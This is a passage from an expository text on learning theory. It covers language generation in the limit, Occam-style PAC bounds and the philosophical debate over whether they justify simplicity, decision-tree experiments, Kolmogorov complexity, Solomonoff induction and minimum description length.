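This case is easy because some unseen number belongs to every set that is still possible. In a harder example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, each language is an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, plus any finite set of other integers. The whole sample might come from those other integers, so no unseen number is certain to be in the target. But a learner can take the two largest numbers seen so far and add their difference to the larger one. Because there are only finitely many extra integers, the two largest numbers will eventually both belong to the progression, and every later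 output will be correct.

Their general algorithm works from a list of the languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. With only positive examples, a learner that always uses the first language that fits the sample can get stuck on one that contains the target and comes before it on the list, although this method worked for identification with labelled strings. The algorithm therefore looks for *critical* languages. A language is critical if it contains the whole sample and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains the sample. After t examples, the algorithm considers the first t languages, takes the last critical one, and outputs that language's first unseen string.

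Suppose L₁ contains all positive integers, L₂ the multiples of 2, L₃ the multiples of 3, and so on. The target is L₂, but the examples start with 12, 24, 36 and continue through the multiples of 12.

- After one example, the algorithm considers only L₁ and outputs 1, which is wrong.
- After two examples, L₂ is critical because it fits and is a subset of L₁. The algorithm outputs 2, which is correct.
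- After three examples, L₃ also fits, but it is not a subset of L₂, so it is not critical. The algorithm continues with L₂.
- After twelve examples, L₁₂ is critical, because it is a subset of all the earlier languages that fit. The algorithm outputs 156, the next multiple of 12.

If 2 then appears as an example, only L₁ and L₂ remain possible, and the algorithm returns to L₂. The algorithm never has to determine whether the target is L₂ or L₁₂, because the multiples of 12 belong to both.

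The general proof follows the same reasoning. Only finitely many languages come before the target on the list. Each one that does not contain the whole target lacks some target string, which eventually appears and rules that language out. Once all of these are ruled out, every earlier language that still fits contains the target, so the target is critical and remains so. Any later critical language must be a subset of the target. The last critical language is therefore the target or a subset of it, and every string the algorithm outputs from it is valid.

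As with identification from labelled strings, the algorithm works with the list in any order, so short descriptions need not come first. But the order can affect which part of the target its outputs come from.

### Valid outputs that cover the target

A learner can meet this standard with a very narrow range of outputs. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, point out that if the target is the set of positive integers, a learner can output unseen powers of 10 forever. For English, it could produce "this generator is good", then "this generator is very good", adding one more "very" each time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can narrow in this way because it may keep moving to smaller and smaller languages. They compare the narrowing to mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a few kinds of output, and the invalid strings it produces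 early on to hallucination.

Under the strictest definition of breadth, the learner must eventually be able to produce every unseen string in the target and nothing else. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the collection meets Angluin's condition. One direction is easy to see if we ignore computing time. Adding the sample to the learner's possible outputs gives the target, so a learner with full breadth has identified it. Gold's theorem rules out such identification for the regular languages.

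They also consider a learner that may miss finitely many strings. This requires only a weaker condition, under which a proper subset of L may contain L's tell-tale set if the subset lacks only finitely many strings of L. One collection that meets only the weaker condition consists of the set of all natural numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. The regular languages fail even the weaker condition. The collection of sets of integers in Gold's proof also fails it, because "from m upwards" leaves out infinitely many integers.

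Negative examples remove this obstacle. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show that valid generation with full breadth is possible for every countable collection when the learner sees strings from outside the target as well as inside it. They suggest that feedback after a language model's initial training may help for this reason, since it can identify wrong outputs.

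*Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei, studies how much of the target a learner can cover from positive examples alone. It puts the strings in a fixed order, for example by importance, and measures the fraction of the target's first n strings that the learner produces before they appear as examples. The *lower density* is the lowest value that this fraction keeps coming arbitrarily close to as n grows. Earlier algorithms could have a lower density of zero, as the powers of 10 do among the positive integers. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that guarantees at least 1/8 for every countable collection, and later improved this to 1/2.

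No deterministic learner can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows the target, because whoever chooses the examples can keep presenting the first string that neither side has used yet, and so take half of the strings up to any point.

Cai and colleagues reach a density of 1/2 with a small change to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm. The original loses coverage when an example contradicts its current guess, because it could not have produced that string from that guess. If it considers new languages too quickly, this can happen often enough to reduce the density to zero. The new version considers more of the list only after its guess has stayed the same for a long waiting period, which doubles at each stage. While it waits, it outputs the first unused strings in its current guess. The number of contradictions that reduce coverage among the first n strings then grows only like the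 logarithm of n, so it is a negligible share of n. If the order of the examples is fixed in advance and so can't depend on the outputs, a randomised learner can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which is the best possible guarantee.

A learner can cover half of the strings overall and still leave large gaps, such as a whole topic or style. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. When the strings lie along a line, the best possible guarantee can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection and the target. A single learner can achieve the best guarantee for every target. In two or more dimensions, as when several numbers describe each string, this is not always possible. The learner that does best for one target may have to do worse for another, so its designer has to decide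 which targets matter more.

For the collection of integers in Gold's proof, a learner can't identify the target or eventually produce all but finitely many of its members, but it can produce valid new numbers from the first example and cover half of the target. When the goal is identification, choosing the smallest description can leave a learner stuck on a language that is too large, while a size limit can make the target learnable by leaving only finitely many candidates. Generation requires neither choosing the smallest description nor limiting size. Its guarantees of validity and density 1/2 hold even if the longest of the first thousand descriptions come first in the list.

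## The Occam theorem of 1987 and the decision-tree experiments

A learner that always returns the smallest automaton consistent with its labelled strings will eventually find the target, but this doesn't help someone who has 1,000 strings and wants to know how far to trust the result. *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) offers a guarantee for samples of a definite size. It shows that a learner predicts well if it can quickly find a nearly smallest hypothesis that fits whatever it has seen. The standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The user picks a risk ε and a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the learner must return a hypothesis with risk at most ε.

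Many people have read the theorem as a proof of Occam's razor, but its proof does not depend on the hypotheses being simple.

### The bound, line by line

Kearns and Vazirani (1994) give the proof in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*. Suppose someone fixes a class H of |H| hypotheses before seeing any data. The learner then gets n i.i.d. examples and returns a hypothesis from H that fits all of them.

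1. Call a hypothesis bad if its risk is above ε. A bad hypothesis labels one new example correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it labels all n correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ.
3. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses. The chance that at least one of them fits the whole sample is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ.
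4. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εn).
5. That number is δ or less as soon as

n ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

A sample this large has probably ruled out every bad hypothesis. In that case, any consistent hypothesis the learner returns has risk at most ε.

Take automata with ten states and two letters. Each machine has 20 moves, each move can lead to any of ten states, and each state either accepts or rejects. With a fixed starting state, there are at most 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰ machines, or about 10²³. This count also covers the languages of smaller machines, because one can always add states that no string reaches. For a risk of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, the bound is

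n ≥ (52.98 + 4.61) / 0.05 ≈ 1,152

So 1,152 labelled strings are enough, whatever distribution they come from. Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers hypotheses that make errors on the sample, would require about ten times as many. The learner doesn't have to return the smallest machine. If a four-state machine and a ten-state machine both fit the 1,152 strings, the guarantee is the same for both.

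### An equally long list of elaborate rules

A class of 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰ elaborate rules, each needing at least a million states as a DFA, would also have ln|H| = 52.98. If someone wrote the list of rules before seeing the data, a rule from it that fits 1,152 examples would have the same guarantee as a ten-state automaton, because the only property of the hypotheses that the proof uses is their number.

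Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, gives another example. He numbers all possible rules in some order and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than n, the number of examples. The rule for m = 3 is number 7.6 trillion, and the number of the rule for m = 7 has almost 700,000 digits, so nearly all of these rules are very long programs. But with 1,000 examples there are only 168 of them, one for each prime up to 1,000. The chance that any rule on this list with a risk of 1% or more fits all 1,000 examples is below 168 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. As Shalizi points out, the bound comes entirely from restricting the search space, and short programs get a good bound because there are few of them.

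The drawback of an arbitrary list is that probably nothing on it will fit. Suppose each of the 10²³ elaborate rules agrees with each label with probability 1/2, like a coin toss. The chance that any of them fits all 1,152 labels is then below 1 in 10³²³. The guarantee still holds, but there is almost certainly no consistent rule for it to apply to. The same happens with ten-state automata if the target is unrelated to them. A good fit from a small class is strong evidence because it rarely happens by luck.

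### Learners that need not find the minimum

Finding the smallest consistent hypothesis is NP-hard for automata and for many kinds of formula, so Blumer and colleagues asked for less. Suppose that inputs are d bits long and that the shortest description of the target takes s bits. In Kearns and Vazirani's version, an *Occam algorithm* returns a consistent hypothesis of at most

(d × s)^α × n^β bits

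for some constants α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1. The hypothesis can be much longer than the target, and it can even grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly than n. This excludes a learner that just stores the examples in a table, since a table takes d + 1 bits per example. With enough examples, the hypothesis takes fewer bits than the labels it reproduces. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, call this model compression.

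The theorem then follows from the finite-class bound. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions of at most L bits, so ln|H| is roughly 0.7 × L. If L grows like n^β, then εn eventually exceeds it, and the sample is then large enough. A weaker limit on length requires more data, because the number of examples needed grows like (1/ε)^(1/(1 − β)), which is (1/ε)^2 at β = 1/2 and (1/ε)^10 at β = 0.9.

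One of Kearns and Vazirani's examples of an Occam algorithm returns the *longest* consistent hypothesis. The inputs have d yes-or-no features, and the target is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "feature 1 is yes and feature 4 is no". The learner starts with all 2d possible conditions and deletes each one that some positive example violates. The conditions it keeps include all those in the target, so its hypothesis also rejects every negative example. The learner is an Occam algorithm because there are only about 3^d such lists, however many examples it sees.

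A shorter list would need fewer examples, but finding the shortest means solving the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard. Each condition excludes some of the negative examples, and the learner needs the fewest conditions that together exclude them all. A greedy learner gets reasonably close by repeatedly choosing the condition that excludes the most remaining negative examples. If the target has five conditions, one of them must exclude at least a fifth of whatever remains, so the remainder shrinks quickly. For 1,000 features, a target with five conditions, a risk of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, the bound gives these figures:

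| Consistent list that the learner returns | Conditions, at most | Sufficient examples | Known fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | 1,000 | about 22,100 | yes |
| Greedy | 40 | about 6,200 | yes |
| Shortest | 5 | about 850 | no |

Here a preference for short hypotheses reduces the amount of data needed, and a learner can get much of that benefit from a hypothesis that is short but not the shortest. For automata, even finding such a hypothesis is computationally intractable in the worst case. An efficient Occam algorithm that returns DFAs would also be an efficient PAC learner that returns DFAs, and Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai showed that no such learner exists unless NP = RP.

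Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. It applies to classes in which one can take any rule, change its label on a finite list of inputs, and still have a rule in the class. If such a class is efficiently PAC learnable, some Occam algorithm learns it. The algorithm runs the PAC learner on the sample, then patches the few remaining errors with a list of exceptions. In their version, the permitted length of the hypothesis depended on δ. Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023). For these classes, being able to learn implies being able to compress, and vice versa, though most people would hardly call a rule with a list of exceptions a simple hypothesis.

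### Whether the theorem supports the razor

In a 1999 review, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos rejected the claim that, of two hypotheses with the same error on the sample, the simpler one probably has lower risk. As Sterkenburg reports, he did not object to preferring simple models for their own sake. In his view, the Occam theorem only covers the case where someone picks a small set of hypotheses in advance and one of them happens to fit. It gives no guidance on which set to pick.

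In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches as many hypotheses as an Occam algorithm but takes the most complex ones instead of the simplest. He argued that it would need no more data, so the theorem can't justify preferring simpler hypotheses. He also argued that both algorithms assume, without stating it, that the hypotheses they search include some similar enough to the target to fit the sample. They need this assumption because nobody knows whether the target itself is among those hypotheses.

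Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann left out part of the definition. The length limit of an Occam algorithm depends on the length of the target and is never below it, so the hypotheses within the limit always include the target and no similarity assumption is needed. An Anti-Occam algorithm's hypotheses are not guaranteed to include the target. They also argue that Anti-Occam algorithms are badly defined, because a rule can have infinitely many descriptions and therefore no longest one. Shalizi considers this last point unfair because he thinks Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined but depend on how the rules are written down, as Occam algorithms do.

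Keinath-Esmail and Louis are right that a learner needs some way to reach the target. But what provides it is an ordered list that contains every hypothesis, and description length is only one way to make such a list. They accept this themselves, and say that any other whole-number measure with a lowest value would do in principle. The order does affect how much data the learner needs. If the target is in place N and the learner returns the first rule that fits, then

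( ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

examples are enough. Every order has exactly N places among its first N, so moving some rules forward means moving others back. Listing short rules first saves data when the target is short and costs data when it is long.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They recommend these algorithms as a practical default for someone who knows little about the target.

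### Trading fit for a smaller class

Sterkenburg defends a version of the razor that advises choosing a small class that still contains good hypotheses. For infinite classes, small means having a low VC dimension, the measure Blumer and colleagues used to extend the theorem in a 1989 follow-up. Domingos had objected that VC dimension doesn't match the usual idea of simplicity. The class of sine curves sin(αx), for example, has only one adjustable number but an infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg replies that a class flexible enough to fit so many patterns can reasonably be called complex. Unlike the length of a formula, VC dimension also stays the same when someone rewrites the hypotheses in another language.

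Followed to the end, the advice to keep the class small leads to a class with one hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn. In a 2026 sequel, Sterkenburg turns to a method that lets the data help decide how far to go. In *structural risk minimisation* (SRM), which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s, the user lines up several classes H₁, H₂ and so on before seeing the data. The user also gives each class a weight w, and the weights add up to at most 1. The learner then returns the hypothesis with the lowest total of

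error rate on the sample + penalty for its class

If a hypothesis belongs to several classes, the lowest penalty counts. For finite classes, Hoeffding's inequality gives the penalty

√( ( ln|H_k| + ln(2 / (w_k δ)) ) / 2n )

Suppose we have 1,000 labelled strings, and H_k contains the automata with at most k states, for k from 1 to 10. Each class has weight 1/10, and δ is 1%. The penalty is then 10.4 percentage points for a machine with four states and 17.4 for one with ten. Suppose also that the best four-state machine mislabels 5% of the sample, that some ten-state machine fits it perfectly, and that no other machine has a lower sum of sample error and penalty than these two. SRM returns the four-state machine, because its sum is 15.4 and the ten-state machine's is 17.4. Unlike automaton learners that require consistency, SRM accepts some errors in exchange for a smaller class.

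Sterkenburg's main argument for this method is that it can lower the penalty a lot and raises it only slightly otherwise. Without the division into ten classes, the penalty would be 17.1 points for every machine. The division lowers it by 6.7 points if a four-state machine is good and raises it by 0.3 points if only a ten-state machine is. The reduction can be larger with more classes. In Sterkenburg's example of 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, the division roughly halves the error term for the 25th class and increases it by only about 2% for the last.

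The user can also use the penalty to judge how far to trust the error rate on the sample. If SRM returns a hypothesis from an early class that fits the sample well, the user has good reason to rely on it. If the hypothesis fits badly or comes from a late class, the user has probably chosen the wrong classes and can choose others.

None of this requires a belief that the world is simple, so Sterkenburg considers it a real justification for trading fit for simplicity. But the guarantee depends on which classes come first. If we replaced the 1,048,576 four-state machines with as many elaborate rules, the penalties wouldn't change, and the users who benefit would be those whose target is close to one of those rules. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory doesn't determine how to divide the hypotheses into classes. The user must also choose the classes before seeing the data. Otherwise, the user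 could build a rule that fits the sample and put it in a class of its own with a tiny penalty.

This is a good argument for committing to some small classes before large ones, but a much weaker one for defining them by counting states, nodes or symbols, because the mathematics works equally well for any other way of forming small classes. Only experiments can show whether the usual measures of size pick out good hypotheses on real problems.

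### Every decision tree that fits

The best-known experiments use *decision trees*. A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of questions about its features. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the label. The size of a tree is usually the number of questions in it.

Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, used a massively parallel computer to build every decision tree that fits a given sample, leaving out trees with any question that did not split the training examples that reached it. In their main experiment, the inputs had five yes-or-no features, A, B, X, Y and Z. The target was "yes" if X, Y and Z were all true or if A and B were both true. The smallest tree that computes this has eight questions. In each of 100 trials, Murphy and Pazzani trained on 20 of the 32 possible inputs and tested on the other 12.

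The average error rose with every added question from seven to 16, but it fell from four questions to five and from six to seven. These drops make some sense, because a tree with fewer than eight questions must get at least one input wrong. Among trees large enough to get every input right, the smaller ones did better. At eight questions, an average of 377 trees fitted the sample, and about 5% of them got every test input right. At 13 questions, 5,069 trees fitted, and only about 1% of them did.

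The small trees might have done badly because of unlucky samples, such as one with almost no positive examples. Murphy and Pazzani removed 31 trials with unrepresentative samples, and four-question trees were still worse than five-question ones. They also chose samples that covered every leaf of a correct tree, and seven-question trees still beat six-question ones by a wide margin. A further test, with 31 training inputs and one test input, is less informative because any tree with fewer than eight questions that fits the 31 training inputs has to be wrong about the last one.

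Averages over all trees of one size don't show what a learner should do with a particular sample. In another 1,000 trials, Murphy and Pazzani therefore recorded the size of the smallest consistent tree and worked out which size was most likely to give the most accurate one:

| Smallest consistent tree | Share of trials | Best size to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 questions | 4.9% | 2 questions |
| 3 questions | 1.7% | 5 questions |
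| 4 questions | 30.0% | 5 questions |
| 5 questions | 35.1% | 5 questions |
| 6 questions | 21.1% | 8 questions |
| 7 questions | 7.1% | 8 questions |
| 8 questions | 0.1% | 8 questions |

In about 60% of the trials, the best size was larger than the minimum. When the smallest tree had six questions, a random consistent tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate 21% of the time. But a learner needs the table to take advantage of this, and it applies only to this target. Without the table, choosing the smallest tree worked better than always choosing one a fixed number of questions larger. Of two randomly chosen consistent trees of different sizes, the smaller was also more likely to be the more accurate.

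The results varied with the problem. For two very simple targets, "A" and "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate. On a problem with eight features, four-question trees were 4% less accurate than five-question ones. Murphy and Pazzani also used two small real-world datasets. The smallest trees were not always the most accurate on data about prescribing contact lenses, but on data about landing the space shuttle, error rose steadily with tree size.

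These findings don't contradict the Occam theorem. There are at most 280,000 trees with four questions about five features. With 20 examples and a failure probability of 1%, the bound guarantees only a risk below 86%, which is worse than guessing. Even with a large sample, as Murphy and Pazzani point out, the theorem would not imply that a hypothesis from a small class beats consistent hypotheses outside it.

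Murphy and Pazzani still recommend simpler hypotheses to a learner that knows nothing about the target. Murphy's 1995 follow-up supports this advice under some conditions. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (Webb, 1996) reports Murphy's finding that preferring small trees worked well when the target was simple, and preferring large trees worked well when it was complex. The smallest trees also did better than the average consistent tree when the data contained irrelevant features, as real data often do.

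### Larger trees with the same fit

Webb tried to discredit the razor on realistic data. He started with C4.5, a widely used program by Ross Quinlan that stops splitting the data once enough of the training examples at a leaf share a label. This can assign a label to large regions that contain no training examples. In Webb's illustration, the inputs have two numerical features, A and B. C4.5 labels everything with A up to 5 as positive because of three positive examples there, all with low values of B. But all five examples with B above 5 are negative. It is unclear how to label a new input with a low A and a high B, since no training examples have that combination.

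Webb's program, C4.5X, goes through the finished tree and looks for such empty regions. It scores the evidence for a label as

(P + 1) / (T + 2)

where T is the number of nearby examples and P is the number of them with that label. Five out of five scores 0.86 and three out of three scores 0.80, so the corner should be negative. C4.5X then adds a question that separates the corner from the rest of the leaf. The new tree is larger, but it gives every training example the same label as before.

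Webb compared the two programs on 13 datasets from a public collection, most of them medical. He split each dataset at random 100 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. These are five of the results for trees that C4.5 had not pruned:

| Dataset | Accuracy, C4.5 | Accuracy, C4.5X | Nodes, C4.5 | Nodes, C4.5X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease | 72.8% | 74.4% | 67 | 100 |
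| Glass type | 74.0% | 75.3% | 43 | 70 |
| Pima diabetes | 70.2% | 71.3% | 165 | 239 |
| Iris flowers | 95.4% | 95.7% | 9 | 16 |
| Hypothyroid | 99.51% | 99.46% | 29 | 48 |

The trees typically grew by about half, and average accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 datasets, all except hypothyroid. Webb repeated the comparison with pruned trees, and accuracy rose on the same 12. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 showed statistically significant gains and two showed significant losses. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, since the 100 splits of a dataset reuse the same examples, but gains on 12 of 13 datasets would be unlikely by chance. The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points.

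On his web page *Occam's razor in machine learning*, Webb calls the belief that less complex classifiers make fewer errors misguided. His experiment is good evidence that extra complexity doesn't always do harm when it leaves the fit unchanged. But C4.5X adds questions where nearby examples point to a different label, so it replaces the preference for small trees with another inductive bias, that similar inputs tend to have the same label. Webb also compared each tree with one enlarged version of itself, not with the smallest consistent tree, which C4.5 does not look for.

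Webb's own tables also contain some evidence for smaller trees. C4.5 can prune a tree by cutting off branches with little support, which may reduce accuracy on the training data. Pruning raised test accuracy on nine of the 13 datasets and lowered it on only one. On the diabetes data, it removed about a third of the nodes and raised accuracy from 70.2% to 72.2%, a larger gain than C4.5X achieved by adding nodes. Pruning with C4.5 and then adding nodes with C4.5X produced the most accurate trees for that dataset, at 72.8%, and these were almost exactly as large as C4.5's original unpruned trees.

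## Choosing the shortest program or description

We can compare decision trees by counting questions and automata by counting states, but neither count lets us compare a tree with an automaton. A general-purpose programming language can express any rule that a computer can apply, so we can write the tree and the automaton as programs and compare their lengths. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proposed this measure in the 1960s, and Solomonoff based a method of prediction on it. Some supporters of this method think it may solve the problem of induction.

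### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

K_U(x) = length of the shortest program that makes U output x

Here U is a universal machine, which can run any program written for any other machine, given a description of that machine. We can think of U as a programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of n bits have a program that saves more than ten bits.

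A classifier is also a program, and Epstein (2022), in *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers*, bounds the average length of the shortest one that fits a labelled sample. This average is at least the entropy of the labels, which is the number of bits of uncertainty left about them when we know the inputs. It exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the process that produces the examples, apart from small terms. If a short rule determines every label, the entropy is zero and the shortest consistent program is short. But if each of 1,000 labels has a 1% chance of being flipped, the entropy is about 81 bits. The shortest consistent program is then at least that long on average, however simple the rule is, because it has to reproduce the flipped labels.

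No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. But this short program would output that string, so the string's complexity would be far below a million bits. It follows that no method is certain to find the shortest program for every string, whereas the smallest automaton can always be found eventually, though the search may take impossibly long.

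### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's learner sees a sequence of bits and gives a probability for the next one. Instead of choosing the shortest program that fits, it uses all the programs that fit and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. The total weight of a string x is

λ_U(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x

where a minimal program is one that has no unneeded bits at its end. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then λ_U(x1) / λ_U(x). Roughly speaking, λ_U(x) is the chance that U prints something starting with x when we choose its program by tossing coins. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide by a supporter, presents this as a compromise between Occam's razor and a principle attributed to Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation that fits the data.

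The method limits how many mistakes the learner can make. Suppose a 50-bit program produces the sequence. That program always fits, so the weight the learner assigns to the bits seen so far never falls below 2^(−50). Each time the learner gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, this weight falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 50 times, however long the sequence is. If a computable process generates the bits at random, the learner's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. This result does not require the bits to be i.i.d.

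### What the constant hides

Both definitions depend on the choice of U. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters for Kolmogorov complexity. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program for U that runs programs for V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x. The interpreter adds the same number of bits for every x, so for a long enough string this constant is a negligible part of the program's total length.

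For a finite sample, the constant can determine which consistent rule has the shortest program. Suppose that in language A the rule "0 forever" takes 20 bits and the elaborate rule "999 zeros, then 1 forever" takes 60. Now define a language B in which the program "1" stands for the elaborate rule, and any program from language A works if we put a 0 in front of it.

| Rule | Bits in language A | Bits in language B |
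|---|---|---|
| 0 forever | 20 | 21 |
| 999 zeros, then 1 forever | 60 | 1 |

Both rules fit a string of 999 zeros. If we count only these two programs, Solomonoff's method in language A gives odds of about a trillion to one that the next bit is 0. In language B, it gives odds of about a million to one that the next bit is 1. The two languages satisfy the invariance theorem with a constant of only 59 bits.

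Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, argues that B is no more artificial than A, because no language is privileged. If programs are written in B, then A needs an interpreter, so each language is the simplest by its own standard. He also shows that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, each hypothesis is the shortest in some universal language.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about ordinary words in 1955. He called an object *grue* if it has been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to opposite predictions about the next one. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler because English has a word for green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a clause about observation to define "green". Neth (2022),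 in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines like B "gruesome". In his illustration, a Python program that prints zeros forever takes two lines and one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes six, but this difference depends on which operations are basic in Python.

Language B does little harm in the long run. If the sequence is all zeros, the limit on bad predictions rises only from 20 to 21, because the thousandth zero rules out the elaborate rule. That difference is negligible over a million bits, but it matters to someone who has to predict the thousandth. The limit applies only to a language chosen before the data arrive, just as structural risk minimisation requires choosing the classes in advance.

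### Whether the guarantee supports Occam's razor

The proof that a learner makes at most 50 bad predictions requires only that the true program has a weight of at least 2^(−50), whatever the reason for that weight. If another weighting gives the true program a weight of w, the limit on bad predictions is log₂(1/w), so the learner's predictions also converge under any weighting that gives every computable process a positive weight.

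Sterkenburg bases his main criticism in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) on this. He argues that Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because it gives some weight to everything, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He made a similar point in 2016. He also cites a theorem that characterises the whole family of Solomonoff priors without using program length. The family consists of exactly the averages over a certain broad class of processes, with any computable set of positive weights. Similarly, the automaton learner succeeds in the limit whatever order it tries the machines in. Favouring short programs reduces the number of mistakes when the true program is short in the chosen language, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will be.

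Solomonoff's method is also uncomputable, as any method with the same guarantee must be. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a bit whose probability is at most 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss. So no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence.

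Supporters reply that we can approximate the ideal, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for this reason. Sterkenburg thinks this advice gives almost no guidance, because for any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Any approximation also loses the reliability that made the original attractive.

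Neth argues that the standard defences also conflict with each other. Supporters answer the objection that the prior depends on a language by pointing out that all Solomonoff priors almost surely converge to the same predictions. Because nobody can compute the prior, they also say that people can use approximations. But the approximations are not guaranteed to converge to one another. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and that sequence may differ between approximations. A result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart then implies that more shared evidence may drive two approximations towards complete disagreement.

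Two computable priors that Neth mentions in a footnote show how this happens, although neither would be a good approximation. One treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and the other assigns a 100% chance to every bit being 0. On a sequence of zeros, the first always gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 0 and the second always gives it a 100% chance, so their predictions never get closer, however long the sequence is.

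Neth considers two possible solutions. Supporters could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible, but they would then have to rule out some computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the method was supposed to avoid. A referee suggested instead that a person could hold the real Solomonoff prior and use the approximation as a tool for calculating. Neth doubts that a person or machine can hold a prior that no physical system could compute.

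Neth's objection seems sound against anyone who claims to have a universal prior. As he says, it does not count against a subjective Bayesian, who already accepts that a prior contains assumptions about the world. It also does not count against someone who picks a language because it suits the subject and says so.

### Minimum description length

*Minimum description length* (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a computable relative of Solomonoff's method. It replaces the universal machine with a code for the rules under consideration, chosen so that a computer can calculate the description lengths. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that the lengths must come from a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. At most 2^k rules can then have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so the finite-class bound applies to them.

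MDL does not require a consistent rule. In the two-part form that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out, the learner picks the model M with the smallest total

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to write down the data D for someone who already has the model.

Suppose two people have the same 1,000 inputs, and one wants to send the other the labels. Without a rule, this takes 1,000 bits. With a rule, the sender describes the rule and then lists its errors. Sending the number of errors, which is between 0 and 1,000, takes about 10 bits. If there are 10 errors, they can be in about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of positions, so specifying the right set takes 78 bits.

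| Part of the message | 50-bit rule, 10 errors | 200-bit rule, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 50 | 200 |
| The number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Their positions | 78 | 0 |
| Total | 138 | 210 |

MDL therefore chooses the 50-bit rule, and would still do so if that rule made 22 errors. This is a good choice if the ten exceptions are noise, but if the labels contain no noise, the 50-bit rule is certainly not the target.

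More data can correct this. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the 50-bit rule makes 100 errors, and its total rises to about 866 bits. If the 200-bit rule still makes no errors, its total is 213 bits. But if the exceptions are noise, a 200-bit rule is very unlikely to fit all 10,000 labels. By Epstein's result, a consistent rule would need at least about 800 bits on average. So MDL can separate noise from structure as the sample grows, although it may get a small sample wrong.

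Another form of MDL, *prequential* coding, never writes the model down. The learner predicts each label before seeing it, encodes the label using fewer bits the higher the probability it gave, and then trains on it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends this for neural networks, where the number of weights is a poor guide to the model's complexity. Researchers had long suspected that the length of a prequential code somehow includes the length of the trained model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this, in which the code's excess length is an upper bound on a description length for the network's weights. But the proof measures that description length relative to the networks that the training method tends to produce, so a different training method would give different lengths, just as a different programming language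 would give different program lengths.

### Networks that have to count

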